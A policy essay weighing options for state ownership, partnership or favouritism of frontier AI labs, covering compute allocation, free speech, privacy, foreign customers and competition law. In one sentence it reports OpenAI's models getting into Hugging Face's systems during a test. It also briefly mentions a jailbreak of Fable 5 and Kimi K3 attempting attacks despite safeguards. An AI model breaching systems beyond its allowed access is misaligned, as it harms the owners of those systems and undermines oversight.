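Schneier and Sanders would have the government split OpenAI and Anthropic each in two once the companies had failed with investors. The part that invents and improves products would become something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress and with staff on civil-service pay. The part that runs the computers would become a utility, like many water and electricity suppliers, with local or regional owners and regulators who decide how much it may charge.

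Under the takeover plan, a user in Ohio might pay a regional utility each month for a chatbot that a federal agency designed. The chatbot would carry no advertising. The agency would train it only on appropriately licensed data and aim for usefulness instead of artificial general intelligence. Gemini would remain a commercial product because the plan doesn't cover Google.

The data rule could delay the first new product. The labs trained their current models on huge amounts of internet text, much of it unlicensed, so the agency would have to buy licences and retrain, or keep selling models that broke its own rule. Civil-service pay could also cause delays. The normal federal pay scale tops out at just under $200,000, and Schneier and Sanders accept that staff who want more can leave.

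Utility pricing also fits AI awkwardly. Regulators normally let a utility recover its running costs, the yearly wear on its equipment, and a return on its investment. Customers would pay $250 million a year for wear on a $10 billion power station that lasts 40 years, but $2 billion a year for wear on $10 billion of AI chips that last five. Rate cases often take most of a year, which is a long time when competing AI products change every few months. Unlike water customers, chatbot users can easily switch to a rival such as Gemini, so an AI utility couldn't count on keeping them while it paid off its chips.

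A private lab can now close an account with little explanation. In *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a city-owned utility had to tell customers how to dispute a bill before it cut them off. A public AI utility would probably have a similar duty before closing an account, which would protect a small business that depends on the service. It would also slow the agency down in banning someone for trying to build a weapon, unless the law let it suspend the account first and hear the appeal afterwards.

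### An allied partnership with licensed operators

Belfield rejects full nationalisation as too expensive and too hard to defend in court. The partnership he proposes would start with one pilot model, trained on jointly bought chips, and grow in stages every one or two years. Companies could still profit from it. He compares it most closely to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies paid in at three levels and received technology and aircraft to match. He notes that the F-35 is notorious for running late and over budget.

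Users could reach the finished model in two ways. The partnership could serve everyone in the member countries directly from its own data centres, which would better protect the model from theft. Or it could give the weights to a licensed public or private operator in each country, which would adapt the model to local needs and sell access. Inspectors would check that operators didn't copy the weights or train dangerous abilities into the model.

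If Britain licensed an operator, a British hospital would have a supplier under British law, with computers nearby and someone in London to handle complaints. The service would probably also be slower or more expensive, because the partnership would get the newest chips first and sell them on to operators only after moving to the next generation. Private developers who stayed outside could build on the partnership's models or train smaller ones.

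In Belfield's own judgement, this design is more legitimate and safer than a purely private or purely national project, but less feasible than either. He expects the US government to make the decisions after consulting allies, who would be free to leave. Barnett and Scher suggest that a partnership could become a fully nationalised project if Washington decided it wanted a decisive advantage over other countries. The first column of the table would then apply to allied users.

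### Serving customers or training the next model

All three designs depend on how the operator divides its chips between serving customers and training the next model, since the same chips can do either. OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

A private lab has a strong reason to keep serving customers, because they pay for its chips. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on computing. A project funded by taxes can do without customers, and its managers may come to see them as using up its chips.

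A simple example gives the size of the problem. It makes four assumptions:

- Before the takeover, 60% of a lab's chips serve users and 40% train models.
- The state moves half of the serving chips to training.
- The chips are equally good at both jobs, and no new ones arrive.
- The price elasticity of demand is −1.5, so that a 1% rise in price reduces use by about 1.5%.

Service falls from 60% of the chips to 30%, which is half of what users had. Training rises from 40% to 70%, a gain of three-quarters. If the state raises prices until demand fits the remaining capacity, the new price *P*₁ and the old price *P*₀ must satisfy

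(*P*₁/*P*₀)^(−1.5) = ½, so *P*₁/*P*₀ = 2^(1/1.5) ≈ 1.59

Prices go up by 59%, and a $20 subscription costs about $32. The result depends heavily on the elasticity, which is a guess:

| Elasticity | Price rise needed to halve use | Effect on revenue |
|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 152% | up 26% |
| −1 | 100% | none |
| −1.5 | 59% | down 21% |
| −3 | 26% | down 37% |

Customers belong near the top of the table if they have no alternative and near the bottom if they can switch to a rival. Many businesses were already watching their AI bills in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40% said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. A company saving that little would not accept a large price rise for long.

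If politicians refused to raise prices, the operator would have to ration. It could lower the limits on free accounts, make people wait, or rank users by importance, with hospitals and government agencies ahead of video-game studios. Rationing would cost the operator more than raising prices. If Anthropic had sold half as much at the same prices in that second quarter, its revenue would have been $5.8 billion, leaving $200 million for everything else after paying for computing. Taxpayers would have had to cover the shortfall. A games studio might also prefer a higher price to a quota, because it could then decide whether the service was worth the money.

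The computing bills would stay the same no matter how many customers left, a danger Kahn (2026) describes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

Some of the example's assumptions are too pessimistic. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, or doubled about every six months. At that pace, a single transfer of half the serving chips would set the service back by half a year. The chips also aren't perfectly interchangeable, because a big training run needs thousands of them wired closely together, while chips used to answer customers can be almost anywhere. This difference matters less than it used to, because a lot of training now consists of having a model attempt tasks and grading the results, which is similar work to answering customers.

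The state could also take chips from other companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used only about 10 to 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. In the AI 2027 scenario, a White House plan would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing from 20% to 50% by taking its rivals' data centres. The rivals' customers would lose their service overnight, without OpenBrain's customers noticing any change.

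Government control might even increase the computing available to a lab's users. Anthropic warns in its filing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent it much of its computing, could put their own needs first. A state-backed lab could use priority orders to be supplied ahead of others, but this would help its users only if the state wanted the computing used for them.

A privately owned lab might also put its own research ahead of its customers. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, the leading company cuts the share of its computing that serves outside users from 33% in 2024 to 13% in late 2027, because using its models for its own research has become more valuable than selling them. The computing behind the service still grows, from the equivalent of 75,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to about 2 million. *Compute Forecast* presents these figures as a best guess, but the reasoning applies to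 any lab that expects AI to speed up its research. A state takeover would strengthen labs' existing incentive to give customers a smaller share of their computing.

### What a state-run chatbot may refuse or favour

The First Amendment's free-speech clause restricts the government, not private companies. OpenAI can have ChatGPT favor one side of an argument or refuse to write campaign leaflets without violating users' constitutional rights. If the government ran ChatGPT, the same choices might violate those rights.

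Turning the lab into a company on paper would not avoid this. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), an artist sued the passenger railway Amtrak for rejecting his political billboard. Amtrak replied that it was a private company under the law that created it. The Supreme Court held that Amtrak was part of the government for free-speech purposes, because the government had set it up by special law for public ends and kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors. Schneier and Sanders's agencies would clearly meet that test, but a lab that the government rescued and meant to sell again might not. In 2017 an appeals court ruled that the mortgage company Fannie Mae, which a federal agency had controlled since 2008, wasn't part of the government because the control was temporary.

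In the secret project and the partnership, the chatbot's operator could stay private, and users challenging a refusal would have to prove that officials were behind it. The Supreme Court confirmed in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech the officials dislike. Coercion would be hard to prove if the company and the officials sat on the same committee and its minutes were secret.

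A government agency would have a serious defence that the chatbot's answers are the agency's own speech. The government may express opinions without giving the other side equal time, as when a health department campaigns against smoking. In *Pleasant Grove City v. Summum* (2009), the Supreme Court let a city choose which donated monuments stood in its park because the monuments were the city's own speech.

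The government-speech defence is weaker for a chatbot that writes a union leaflet for one user and a reply from management for the next. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), the Supreme Court refused to treat registered trademarks as government speech, because the government would then be "babbling prodigiously and incoherently". In 2001, the Court ruled that when Congress pays for poor people's lawyers, it can't forbid those lawyers to challenge welfare laws, because a lawyer speaks for the client. Much of what people ask a chatbot to do, such as drafting their letters and essays, is closer to the lawyer's work than to government speech.

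Courts would more likely treat the chatbot as a public service that may leave out whole subjects for good reason but may not take sides within them. Two precedents would help an agency defend such limits. In 2003 the Supreme Court upheld a law that made libraries filter out pornography if they took federal money for internet access, partly because adults could ask a librarian to turn the filter off. When Lebron's case went back to a lower court, Amtrak won because it had kept all political advertisements off that billboard.

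Under this approach, an agency could refuse to explain how to make nerve gas, and could probably refuse to write any campaign material, but it could not write speeches in favour of a tax cut and refuse to write them against it. A slant would be much harder to deal with than a refusal. If the model answered both requests but did slightly better on one, a user would need thousands of paired tests to prove it, and the agency could blame the training data. But people choose that data and decide which answers to reward, and their opinions inevitably affect those choices.

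Officials have already shown an interest in those choices. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". If the government owned a lab, it could change the model that everyone uses, whereas as a customer it could only buy from another company. An agency tired of lawsuits might instead stop the chatbot from discussing politics, religion and history at all, which would be lawful but would make it much less useful.

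### Who could read the conversations

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their marriages and their tax problems. At present, an investigator who wants a user's conversations generally has to make a legal demand to the company, which can object. If a federal agency ran the service, the government would already have those conversations.

The law would still limit police access to that agency's records. The Supreme Court held in *Ex parte Jackson* (1878) that the government needs a warrant to open a sealed letter, even though it carries the mail. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts how agencies share records about citizens and permanent residents. It also forbids agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, which would cover much of any chatbot's logs. But the act makes exceptions for authorised law enforcement and for records that a statute or the person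 concerned allows, so an agency could get round the ban by having every user tick a consent box.

Supporters of public ownership can fairly argue that private users have little protection to lose. The United States has no general privacy law for consumers, a company can rewrite its privacy policy, and a company that sells advertising gains from knowing its users well. Congress could give a public chatbot stricter rules than any lab has adopted. It already has strict rules for the census, whose staff can go to prison for revealing an individual's answers.

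The census is also the best argument against relying on such rules. Congress suspended its confidentiality during the Second World War, and the historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer later found that the Census Bureau had given the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area. Deleting conversations quickly would protect users better than promising to keep them secret, because deleted logs can't be handed over. But the agency would need some of those logs to catch people who use the model for hacking.

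Fear alone could change how people use the service. The Supreme Court recognized this in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), when it struck down a law that made people ask the Post Office in writing for communist literature from abroad. The Court thought few people would send in the request if doing so would reveal to the government what they read. Jonathon Penney found in *Chilling Effects* (2016) that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about American surveillance. A teacher with an embarrassing medical question, or an immigrant with a question about a visa, might not ask the chatbot.

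Some business customers would have to leave. A criminal defence lawyer could hardly draft a case on a computer owned by the government that employs the prosecutor. A bank would be giving its internal memos to the government that inspects it. Federal employees commit a crime if they reveal trade secrets without authority, but the bank would worry about officials reading its secrets even if they never revealed them. The split in Schneier and Sanders's plan could help, though they don't propose it for that purpose. If a local utility kept the conversations and the federal agency never received them, federal officials would again have to ask someone else for them.

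### Foreign customers and broken contracts

During the June shutdown, foreign users at least had Anthropic arguing for the return of Fable 5. Under state ownership, the government that ordered the shutdown would also be the supplier, and nobody inside it would have Anthropic's incentive to argue for foreign customers.

European customers would also find it harder to send personal data to the lab. In 2020 the European Union's highest court struck down an agreement on sending such data to the United States, because American intelligence agencies had too much access to it. Its 2023 replacement was open only to companies under certain American regulators, so a federal agency couldn't have joined. A German insurer that uses Claude to sort claims would need a new legal basis for sending those claims to the US government, and its customers could challenge the transfers.

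The Global Positioning System (GPS), which Belfield mentions as a military project that became a civilian one, is a more hopeful comparison. The US military runs it and lets anyone use it for free. Until May 2000 the military deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate than its own, much as the public gets the weaker Agent-3-mini in AI 2027. European governments decided to build their own system, Galileo, partly so that they wouldn't depend on American goodwill. But another GPS user costs the Pentagon nothing, whereas every extra chatbot user takes up chips. A state short of computing power therefore has a reason to turn foreigners away even when it is on good terms with their governments.

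Foreign governments can improve their position by having something to withhold. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* argues that other countries would hesitate to cut off a continent that owned a good share of the world's AI computing. Under Belfield's plan, an ally whose licensed operator held a copy of the weights would be safer still, since Washington could cancel the licence but couldn't quickly remove the copy.

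Domestic customers would also have weaker contracts. They could sue the US government for breaking a contract, as they can a private lab, but the government owes no damages when the breach results from a general act for the public good. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), a merchant who had bought silk from one part of the government lost money when another part stopped silk from travelling by rail, and he received no damages. A company whose state-run AI service disappeared in a national emergency could expect the same result, and would be wise to keep a second supplier.

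### Free access and freedom from advertisers

Supporters of public ownership hope above all that it would open AI to people who can't pay. Schneier and Sanders don't actually promise free use, since their utilities would charge ratepayers. A free basic service would need a subsidy, though perhaps not a very large one. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026 and has around a billion users. If half of that money goes on serving them, as in 2025, then

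$25 billion ÷ 1 billion users = $25 per user per year

That average covers both people who ask one question a week and programmers who run the model all day. At that rate, a free service with sensible limits for 100 million Americans would cost about $2.5 billion a year. The research half would be the bigger burden, at another $25 billion. That is an eighth of the $200 billion that Schneier and Sanders say Congress oversees in total research spending.

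A free service would also need uninterrupted funding. Most federal agencies can't spend money unless Congress approves it each year, and in autumn 2025 much of the government closed for 43 days because Congress couldn't agree on funding. The Postal Service, which is funded by its own fees, kept delivering. An AI utility with paying customers could also keep running during a shutdown, and might use part of their fees to pay for service for people on low incomes, as some electricity companies do.

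Freedom from advertisers would be easier to achieve, because a single clause in the law could ban advertisements. A ban would remove OpenAI's existing incentive to keep users talking and to please the brands that pay it. Whether the answers became more trustworthy would depend on how well the law also kept politicians from influencing them. American public broadcasting had an independent corporation between Congress and the stations to protect them from political influence. In July 2025, after President Trump had accused the broadcasters NPR and PBS of bias, Congress took back about $1.1 billion that it had already granted, and the corporation shut down. A chatbot agency would need fixed terms for its directors, several years of funding at a time and published rules on what the model refuses, though a determined Congress could still undo all three.

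Schneier and Sanders also want the models to be open, and openness might do more for users than any of the legal safeguards. If the agency published the weights, a lawyer could run the model on an office computer where no official could read the files, and a customer abroad could keep using it whatever the US government decided. Researchers could test it for political slant. Public labs in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already develop models for public use. But the government could never withdraw an open model as it withdrew Fable 5, and anyone could remove the model's built-in safeguards. An agency under pressure from the Pentagon would probably open its older models and keep the best one closed, so users of the best model would still need all the legal safeguards.

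## Competition when the state owns, merges or favours labs

When Fable 5 became unavailable in June 2026, its users could still buy Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. Under state control, customers' alternatives would depend on how the state intervened. A merger of all the labs would leave only one leading American supplier. If the government backed one lab against private rivals, customers could still buy the rivals' models, but those companies would compete at a disadvantage. Small government stakes in several labs would change little at first, although the government would profit from companies it also regulates.

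### Prices and research at a merged lab

A simple market shows what a merger could do to prices. Suppose demand is

*P* = 100 − *Q*

where *P* is the price and *Q* is the number of units sold, and each unit costs 60 to supply. If several labs sell equally good models, they undercut one another until the price falls to 60, and customers buy 40 units. A merged lab that wanted the highest profit would charge 80 and sell 20. Customers would pay a third more and get half as much. Real labs' models differ, which already lets them charge more than the bare cost of running them, so the actual rise would probably be smaller.

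In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that a monopolist also has less reason to innovate. Suppose a new technique cuts the unit cost from 60 to 50:

| Who has the new technique | Profit before | Profit after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A monopolist | (80 − 60) × 20 = 400 | (75 − 50) × 25 = 625 | 225 |
| One firm in a competitive market | 0 | (60 − 50) × 40 = 400 | 400 |

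The monopolist lowers its price to 75 and sells five more units. The competitive firm charges just under 60, which its rivals can't match without losing money, and takes the whole market. The competitive firm ends up with less profit than the monopolist but gains more from the technique, because the monopolist was already earning 400. If the technique cost 300 to develop, only the competitive firm would pay for it.

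The same reasoning applies to better models, not just cheaper ones. Some of Fable 5's buyers would otherwise have bought Opus, so not all of their spending is new revenue for Anthropic. If Anthropic were the only lab, nearly all of Fable 5's customers would come from Opus, and the company could delay spending on the next model. With OpenAI in the market, Anthropic would lose those customers if it waited.

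Arrow's argument is weaker when rivals copy quickly. If the figures in the table are yearly profits and other labs match the technique after three months, the competitive firm earns only 100 from it, while the monopolist earns an extra 225 every year. Competition would then encourage research mainly through fear, since a lab that stops improving loses its customers.

New companies would struggle to challenge a merged lab. They would need scarce chips, experienced researchers and possibly permission to release a model, and the government would influence all of these while running the existing supplier. The government would also be reviewing the safety of its own model, and a safety agency that wanted to hold that model back would have to overrule the officials in charge of it. Antitrust law might not help customers either. In *United States Postal Service v. Flamingo Industries* (2004), the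 Supreme Court held that the antitrust laws don't apply to the Postal Service, because it is part of the federal government. A lab run as a federal agency would probably be exempt too.

### What a merged lab could do better

A state lab doesn't have to maximise profit. If it sold at cost, the new technique would lower the price from 60 to 50, and the benefit to customers (the most they would pay, minus what they do pay) would rise by 450, from 800 to 1,250. That is more than either private firm would gain. A public lab that cared only about its customers would therefore have the strongest reason to innovate.

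But nobody at the lab would earn that 450. Officials would have to want it on the customers' behalf, and Congress would have to fund the research from taxes, because a lab that sells at cost makes no profit to fund it. Rivalry with China might persuade Congress to keep funding the research, but it would also steer the work towards hacking and weapons, which does little for an insurer that wants help processing claims.

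Another reply to Arrow is that large, secure companies can afford more research. AT&T's telephone monopoly paid for Bell Labs, which invented the transistor in 1947. In 1956, an antitrust settlement made AT&T license its existing patents for free. The economist Martin Watzinger and colleagues found that other companies then built more inventions on those patents, except in telecommunications, where AT&T could still shut competitors out. A merged AI lab might also make important discoveries but leave many of their uses undeveloped.

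A merger would also end duplicated training runs. If three labs each spend $10 billion training similar models, the country pays $30 billion for roughly the ability of one model. Some of that duplication is useful. If each lab had an independent 40% chance of finding an important new method, the chance that at least one would find it would be 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. A merged lab could keep three separate teams, but one set of managers would decide which to shut down.

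The remaining argument for a merger is that a lab with no domestic rival has less reason to skip safety tests so it can launch first.

### One Western project or several

The research group Forethought examined this argument in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Its best guess was that putting all Western work on human-level AI into one project would do more harm than good, mainly by concentrating power, but the group stressed that it was very unsure.

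Forethought accepts that a single project would reduce racing between Western labs, but perhaps not by much, because teams inside the project could still race and regulation could slow separate labs. Competition can also make labs safer, because rivals look for faults in one another's models and publish safety research to appear responsible. The events of 2026 partly support this. Researchers at Amazon, which sells its own models as well as Claude, found the Fable 5 jailbreak, and four companies began drafting a common way to score such flaws. But competition didn't stop OpenAI's models from getting into Hugging Face's systems during a test, and Congress hasn't passed a law that would slow the labs.

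A single project's effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooled computing could give the United States a longer lead, and the project could use some of that lead to pause when its models became dangerous. Forethought points out that China might respond by merging its own labs. A project funded on a promise to beat China would also find it politically difficult to stop.

A single project has fewer systems to defend and could get more help with security from the government, but it would also attract more determined spies. Suppose each of three labs has a 10% chance a year of losing its model weights to a thief, independently of the others. The chance that at least one loses them is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A single project would be safer if its own risk stayed below 27%, nearly three times the risk at each separate lab. But the government could also improve security at all three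 labs without merging them. If it cut each lab's risk to 3%, their combined risk would be about 9%, and a merged project would be safer only if its risk were lower than that.

Forethought's argument about power has held up best. Competing labs have a strong reason to sell good models to the public, whereas a single project could keep its best model for itself and the government. A single project would also leave fewer independent experts able to expose misconduct. Anthropic could sue the Pentagon in 2026 and keep selling Claude because it was a separate company with other customers, which a national lab would not be. Still, power over AI is already concentrated. Anthropic's seven founders control most of the votes in their company, and Forethought concedes that a merger matters less if a few people would be in charge anyway.

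Views of a merger also depend on how dangerous people think the technology is. Each separate project is another chance for someone to build a system nobody can control. Forethought's paper puts the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%. Someone who thought it was 50% could reasonably prefer one project, and might welcome a bureaucracy that slowed it down.

Forethought suggests a compromise in which the central project would do only the basic training and safety testing. It would have to share models close to its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. Customers could then choose on price and service, though every product would share the faults of the same underlying model. The government could also end the arrangement later, since the project could survive without it.

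Labs might merge even without government intervention. Forethought notes that two projects can both cover their costs only if total market revenue is more than twice the cost of one. If annual revenue were $100 billion and each lab needed $30 billion a year for training, three labs could survive. If training costs doubled while revenue stayed the same, only one could survive.

### One lab with the government behind it

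The government can favour a lab without owning any of it, by giving it large contracts, first claim on scarce chips or faster permission to launch. Faster permission could be worth the most, because in the earlier example a hold cost a lab about twenty times as much if only that lab had to wait. An official could therefore give one lab a large advantage just by processing a rival's paperwork more slowly.

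The fear of such delays would also discourage research. Suppose a lab is deciding whether to spend $10 billion on a model. The model will earn $12 billion if it launches on time, but only $6 billion if officials hold it until a rival catches up. If *p* is the chance of a hold, the lab's expected earnings in billions of dollars are

12 − 6*p*

This covers the $10 billion only if *p* is less than one in three. Investors in a start-up would do the same calculation. The favoured lab would then face weaker competition, so it might slow down too.

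A lab with public money could sell below cost at first, then raise prices once its rivals had left the market. Antitrust law would give those rivals little protection. Under *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco* (1993), a company that complains about below-cost prices must show that the seller is likely to recover its losses later, and a lab that taxpayers support might never need to recover them.

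A public lab could also make the market more competitive if it had to follow the same rules as everyone else. If the private labs in Arrow's market had quietly settled on a price of 80, a public lab selling at 60 would force them to lower their prices. The government would have to give private labs equal access to chips and equal treatment in release decisions, which is hard to guarantee when the same officials want their own lab to succeed.

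Belgium's state telephone company, RTT, once had a conflict of interest because it sold telephones and also decided which competitors' telephones people could connect to its network. In 1991 the European Community's highest court ruled that one company could not hold both roles. A government with its own lab would similarly need to give release decisions to a body independent of the lab's managers.

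The US government faced suspicions of favouritism in 2026 even though it owned no lab. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* called it understandable to worry that officials could use model reviews and export controls to discipline companies as well as to ensure safety. The Council on Foreign Relations blamed the lack of an AI law, which left the government to improvise with powers meant for other purposes. Such powers let officials treat two labs differently without having to explain why. In June OpenAI also limited a launch, but only Anthropic had to withdraw models already on sale.

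### Small stakes in several labs

If the government owned 5% of each leading lab, as OpenAI reportedly proposed, it would have little reason to prefer one of them. Every $100 million of profit that moved from OpenAI to Anthropic would cost the government $5 million on its OpenAI shares and earn it $5 million on its Anthropic shares. As a shareholder, it would also have no financial reason to want the labs to compete, because it would do best if they all charged high prices.

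Some evidence suggests that shared owners can weaken competition. In 2018 the economists José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated that US air fares were 3 to 7% higher because the same investment funds owned shares in competing airlines. Other economists re-examined the data and found no such effect. A government with non-voting shares would have less influence over the labs' managers than investment funds, which can vote their shares, have over the managers of airlines.

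The government already has a larger financial interest in the labs through taxes than a 5% stake would give it. If higher prices raised the labs' taxable profits by $10 billion, the 21% federal corporate tax would bring in $2.1 billion, while 5% of the after-tax profit would be $395 million. The shares would matter more politically, because their value changes as soon as investors hear about a new rule. At Anthropic's first-day value of about $1.75 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $87.5 billion. A safety rule that cut the share price by a tenth would reduce the value of the public's stake by almost $9 billion, and the companies would tell voters about the loss.

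Government shareholdings in AI companies would put start-ups at greater risk than the big labs. The government would lose money whenever a company it partly owned lost business to one it didn't, so regulators would have a reason to be strict with newcomers and with open-weight models. The government could reduce this bias by buying a small share of every sizeable AI company, including new ones. It could also put the shares in a fund whose managers had no contact with regulators, although the president and Congress would still know what the fund owned.

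In the United States, a company could challenge a biased regulator in court. The Supreme Court ruled in *Ward v. Village of Monroeville* (1972) that a mayor couldn't judge traffic cases when the fines provided much of the village's income. But AI dividends would be a tiny part of federal revenue, so a lab or start-up would have a much weaker case than the motorist in *Ward* did.

Small government stakes would harm competition the least of these arrangements. The labs would still set their own prices and compete for customers, so most of the pressure to improve would remain.

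### Rivals outside Washington's control

Foreign labs and open-weight models limit what a merged or favoured lab can charge. If an open model can do a task for $2 and the lab's model saves the customer another $5 of work, the lab can charge up to $7. If the open model improves until the lab's model saves only $1 of work, the limit drops to $3.

They also give a merged lab a reason to keep improving. In Arrow's market, suppose a Chinese lab might develop the cheaper technique first. It could then charge just under 60 and take every customer, leaving the merged lab with nothing. If the merged lab got the technique first, it would earn 625, so developing it first is worth the full 625 instead of the 225 it would gain with no rival. The economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made this argument about monopolists in 1982. The argument holds only if customers are free to buy from the challenger.

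Epoch AI, a research group, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general ability. It also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period came from the United States. Europe's best-known lab, Mistral in Paris, also publishes open-weight models, but Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, cites a Hugging Face finding that a Chinese lab made the most capable open model in almost every month of 2026. A European company that wants to avoid American suppliers and still have the best open model will usually end up with a Chinese one.

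Government tests give similar results. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured a gap in hacking ability of four to seven months, down from six to 10 months through most of 2025. A US hold on a dangerous model could therefore keep similar abilities from attackers for perhaps half a year. Woodward and Rogoyski also report that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the July tests.

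The gap changes with each launch. In October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' index (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). By early December, it was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models (EconoTimes, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*). Ahmed (2026) warned in late November that Chinese labs could fall up to nine months behind because of chip export controls and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a rival's answers (*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*).

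Even a model that is months behind can hold prices down. Park, writing for the news site Forkast and citing CNBC figures, reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash costs $0.14 per million input tokens, compared with $5 for GPT-5.5. V4 Flash is the weaker model, but many jobs don't need the best one. According to Nolan, Fable 5 accounted for only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of what they spent on its models. Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian concluded that businesses won't pay extra for the best model when a cheaper one is good enough. A merged lab could therefore raise prices most for customers with the hardest problems and for those who can't use Chinese models for security reasons.

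The US government could weaken this competition by restricting Chinese models at home. In Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, argued that American lab chiefs were lobbying against open-weight models because they saw the models as a serious threat. If the government owned shares in those labs, it would have a financial reason to restrict the models. It couldn't restrict them abroad, however, and Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading. China could also stop its labs from publishing new weights. Customers would then keep the models they already had but get no better ones.

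### Did customers leave after June?

The June shutdown worried foreign customers. Woodward and Rogoyski record the French president's warning that European governments couldn't build on models that might disappear overnight. Within two weeks, Shen (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* that the shutdown had created an opening for Chinese labs. CEPA, a think tank, wrote that European and Asian customers were looking for less erratic suppliers.

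The growth in use of Chinese models is clearest on OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many models. Fortune (2026) reported in August that American models' share of OpenRouter's traffic had dropped from about 70% to 30% in a year. Chinese models' share of the tokens used by American companies on the platform reached a record 58% by mid-July.

Most of this shift came before the shutdown. Park reports that Chinese models accounted for at least 30% of business use on OpenRouter in every week since 8 February, up from an average of 11% over the previous year. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) found that Chinese models had led the platform for 30 weeks in a row by 22 November, which means their lead began around the start of May, about six weeks before the Commerce Department's letter. The rise from Park's weekly peak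 of 46% to Fortune's 58% came after June, but Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July, and low prices were attracting customers throughout.

OpenRouter's figures also overstate how much business the American labs have lost. Yicai Global points out that they leave out sales through the labs' own services, cloud companies and consumer apps. Developers who use OpenRouter have chosen a service that makes switching models easy. The figures also count tokens rather than spending. If 60% of tokens went to a model costing $0.14 per million and 40% to one costing $5, the cheaper model would get only 4% of the spending.

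Ramp's payment data, which cover American businesses, show a much smaller shift. Nolan reports that 6.1% of the businesses that paid for AI in July paid for platforms that host open and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January. Anthropic's share of businesses rose by 1.1 points to 43.5% in July, the month after the shutdown, and OpenAI's rose slightly to 39.7%. Kharazian found that the growth of open models hadn't yet reduced spending on either lab.

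Some companies did switch. Thomson Reuters, citing cost and specialisation, moved document-review work from Claude to a model it had built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, and the legal software company Harvey built a model on Kimi K3. Fortune (2026) reported that consumers downloaded Kimi's app more than 930,000 times in the week after K3's launch, and that Moonshot had to suspend new subscriptions because it was running out of computing capacity. That shortage limits how many customers Moonshot could take from an American lab on its own, though other companies can host its open models.

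The shutdown therefore seems to have led few customers, if any, to switch, at least in the United States. It was brief, and other American models stayed on sale. A merger of all the American labs would give foreign customers a stronger reason to leave, because no American alternative would remain.

### What competition law allows

The Clayton Act of 1914 bans private labs from merging if the merger may substantially reduce competition. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans them from making agreements that unreasonably restrict trade.

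The federal agencies judge a merger partly by adding up the squares of the companies' market shares. Under their 2023 guidelines, they presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the total by more than 100 and leaves it above 1,800. If four labs had 40%, 35%, 15% and 10% of a market, the total would be 3,150. A merger of the two largest would raise it by 2,800, to 5,950, so the agencies would presume that the merger was illegal. The companies could try to rebut the presumption, and a lab close to bankruptcy could argue that it had no other suitable buyer, which might allow a rescue merger.

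The rules on cooperation are less clear. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes ways labs could usefully cooperate, such as testing one another's models, sharing accident reports, pooling computing for safety work and agreeing to pause if a model proves dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic already tested each other's models in 2025, and six companies share safety information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. But Felstead argues that even the possibility of an antitrust case can discourage deeper cooperation. In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators to explain what the law allowed.

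A joint pause would be the riskiest agreement, because competitors would be agreeing to withhold products from customers. Good intentions may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful, and ruled against the society. The labs could argue that a temporary pause to fix a particular danger is different, but a court might not accept this.

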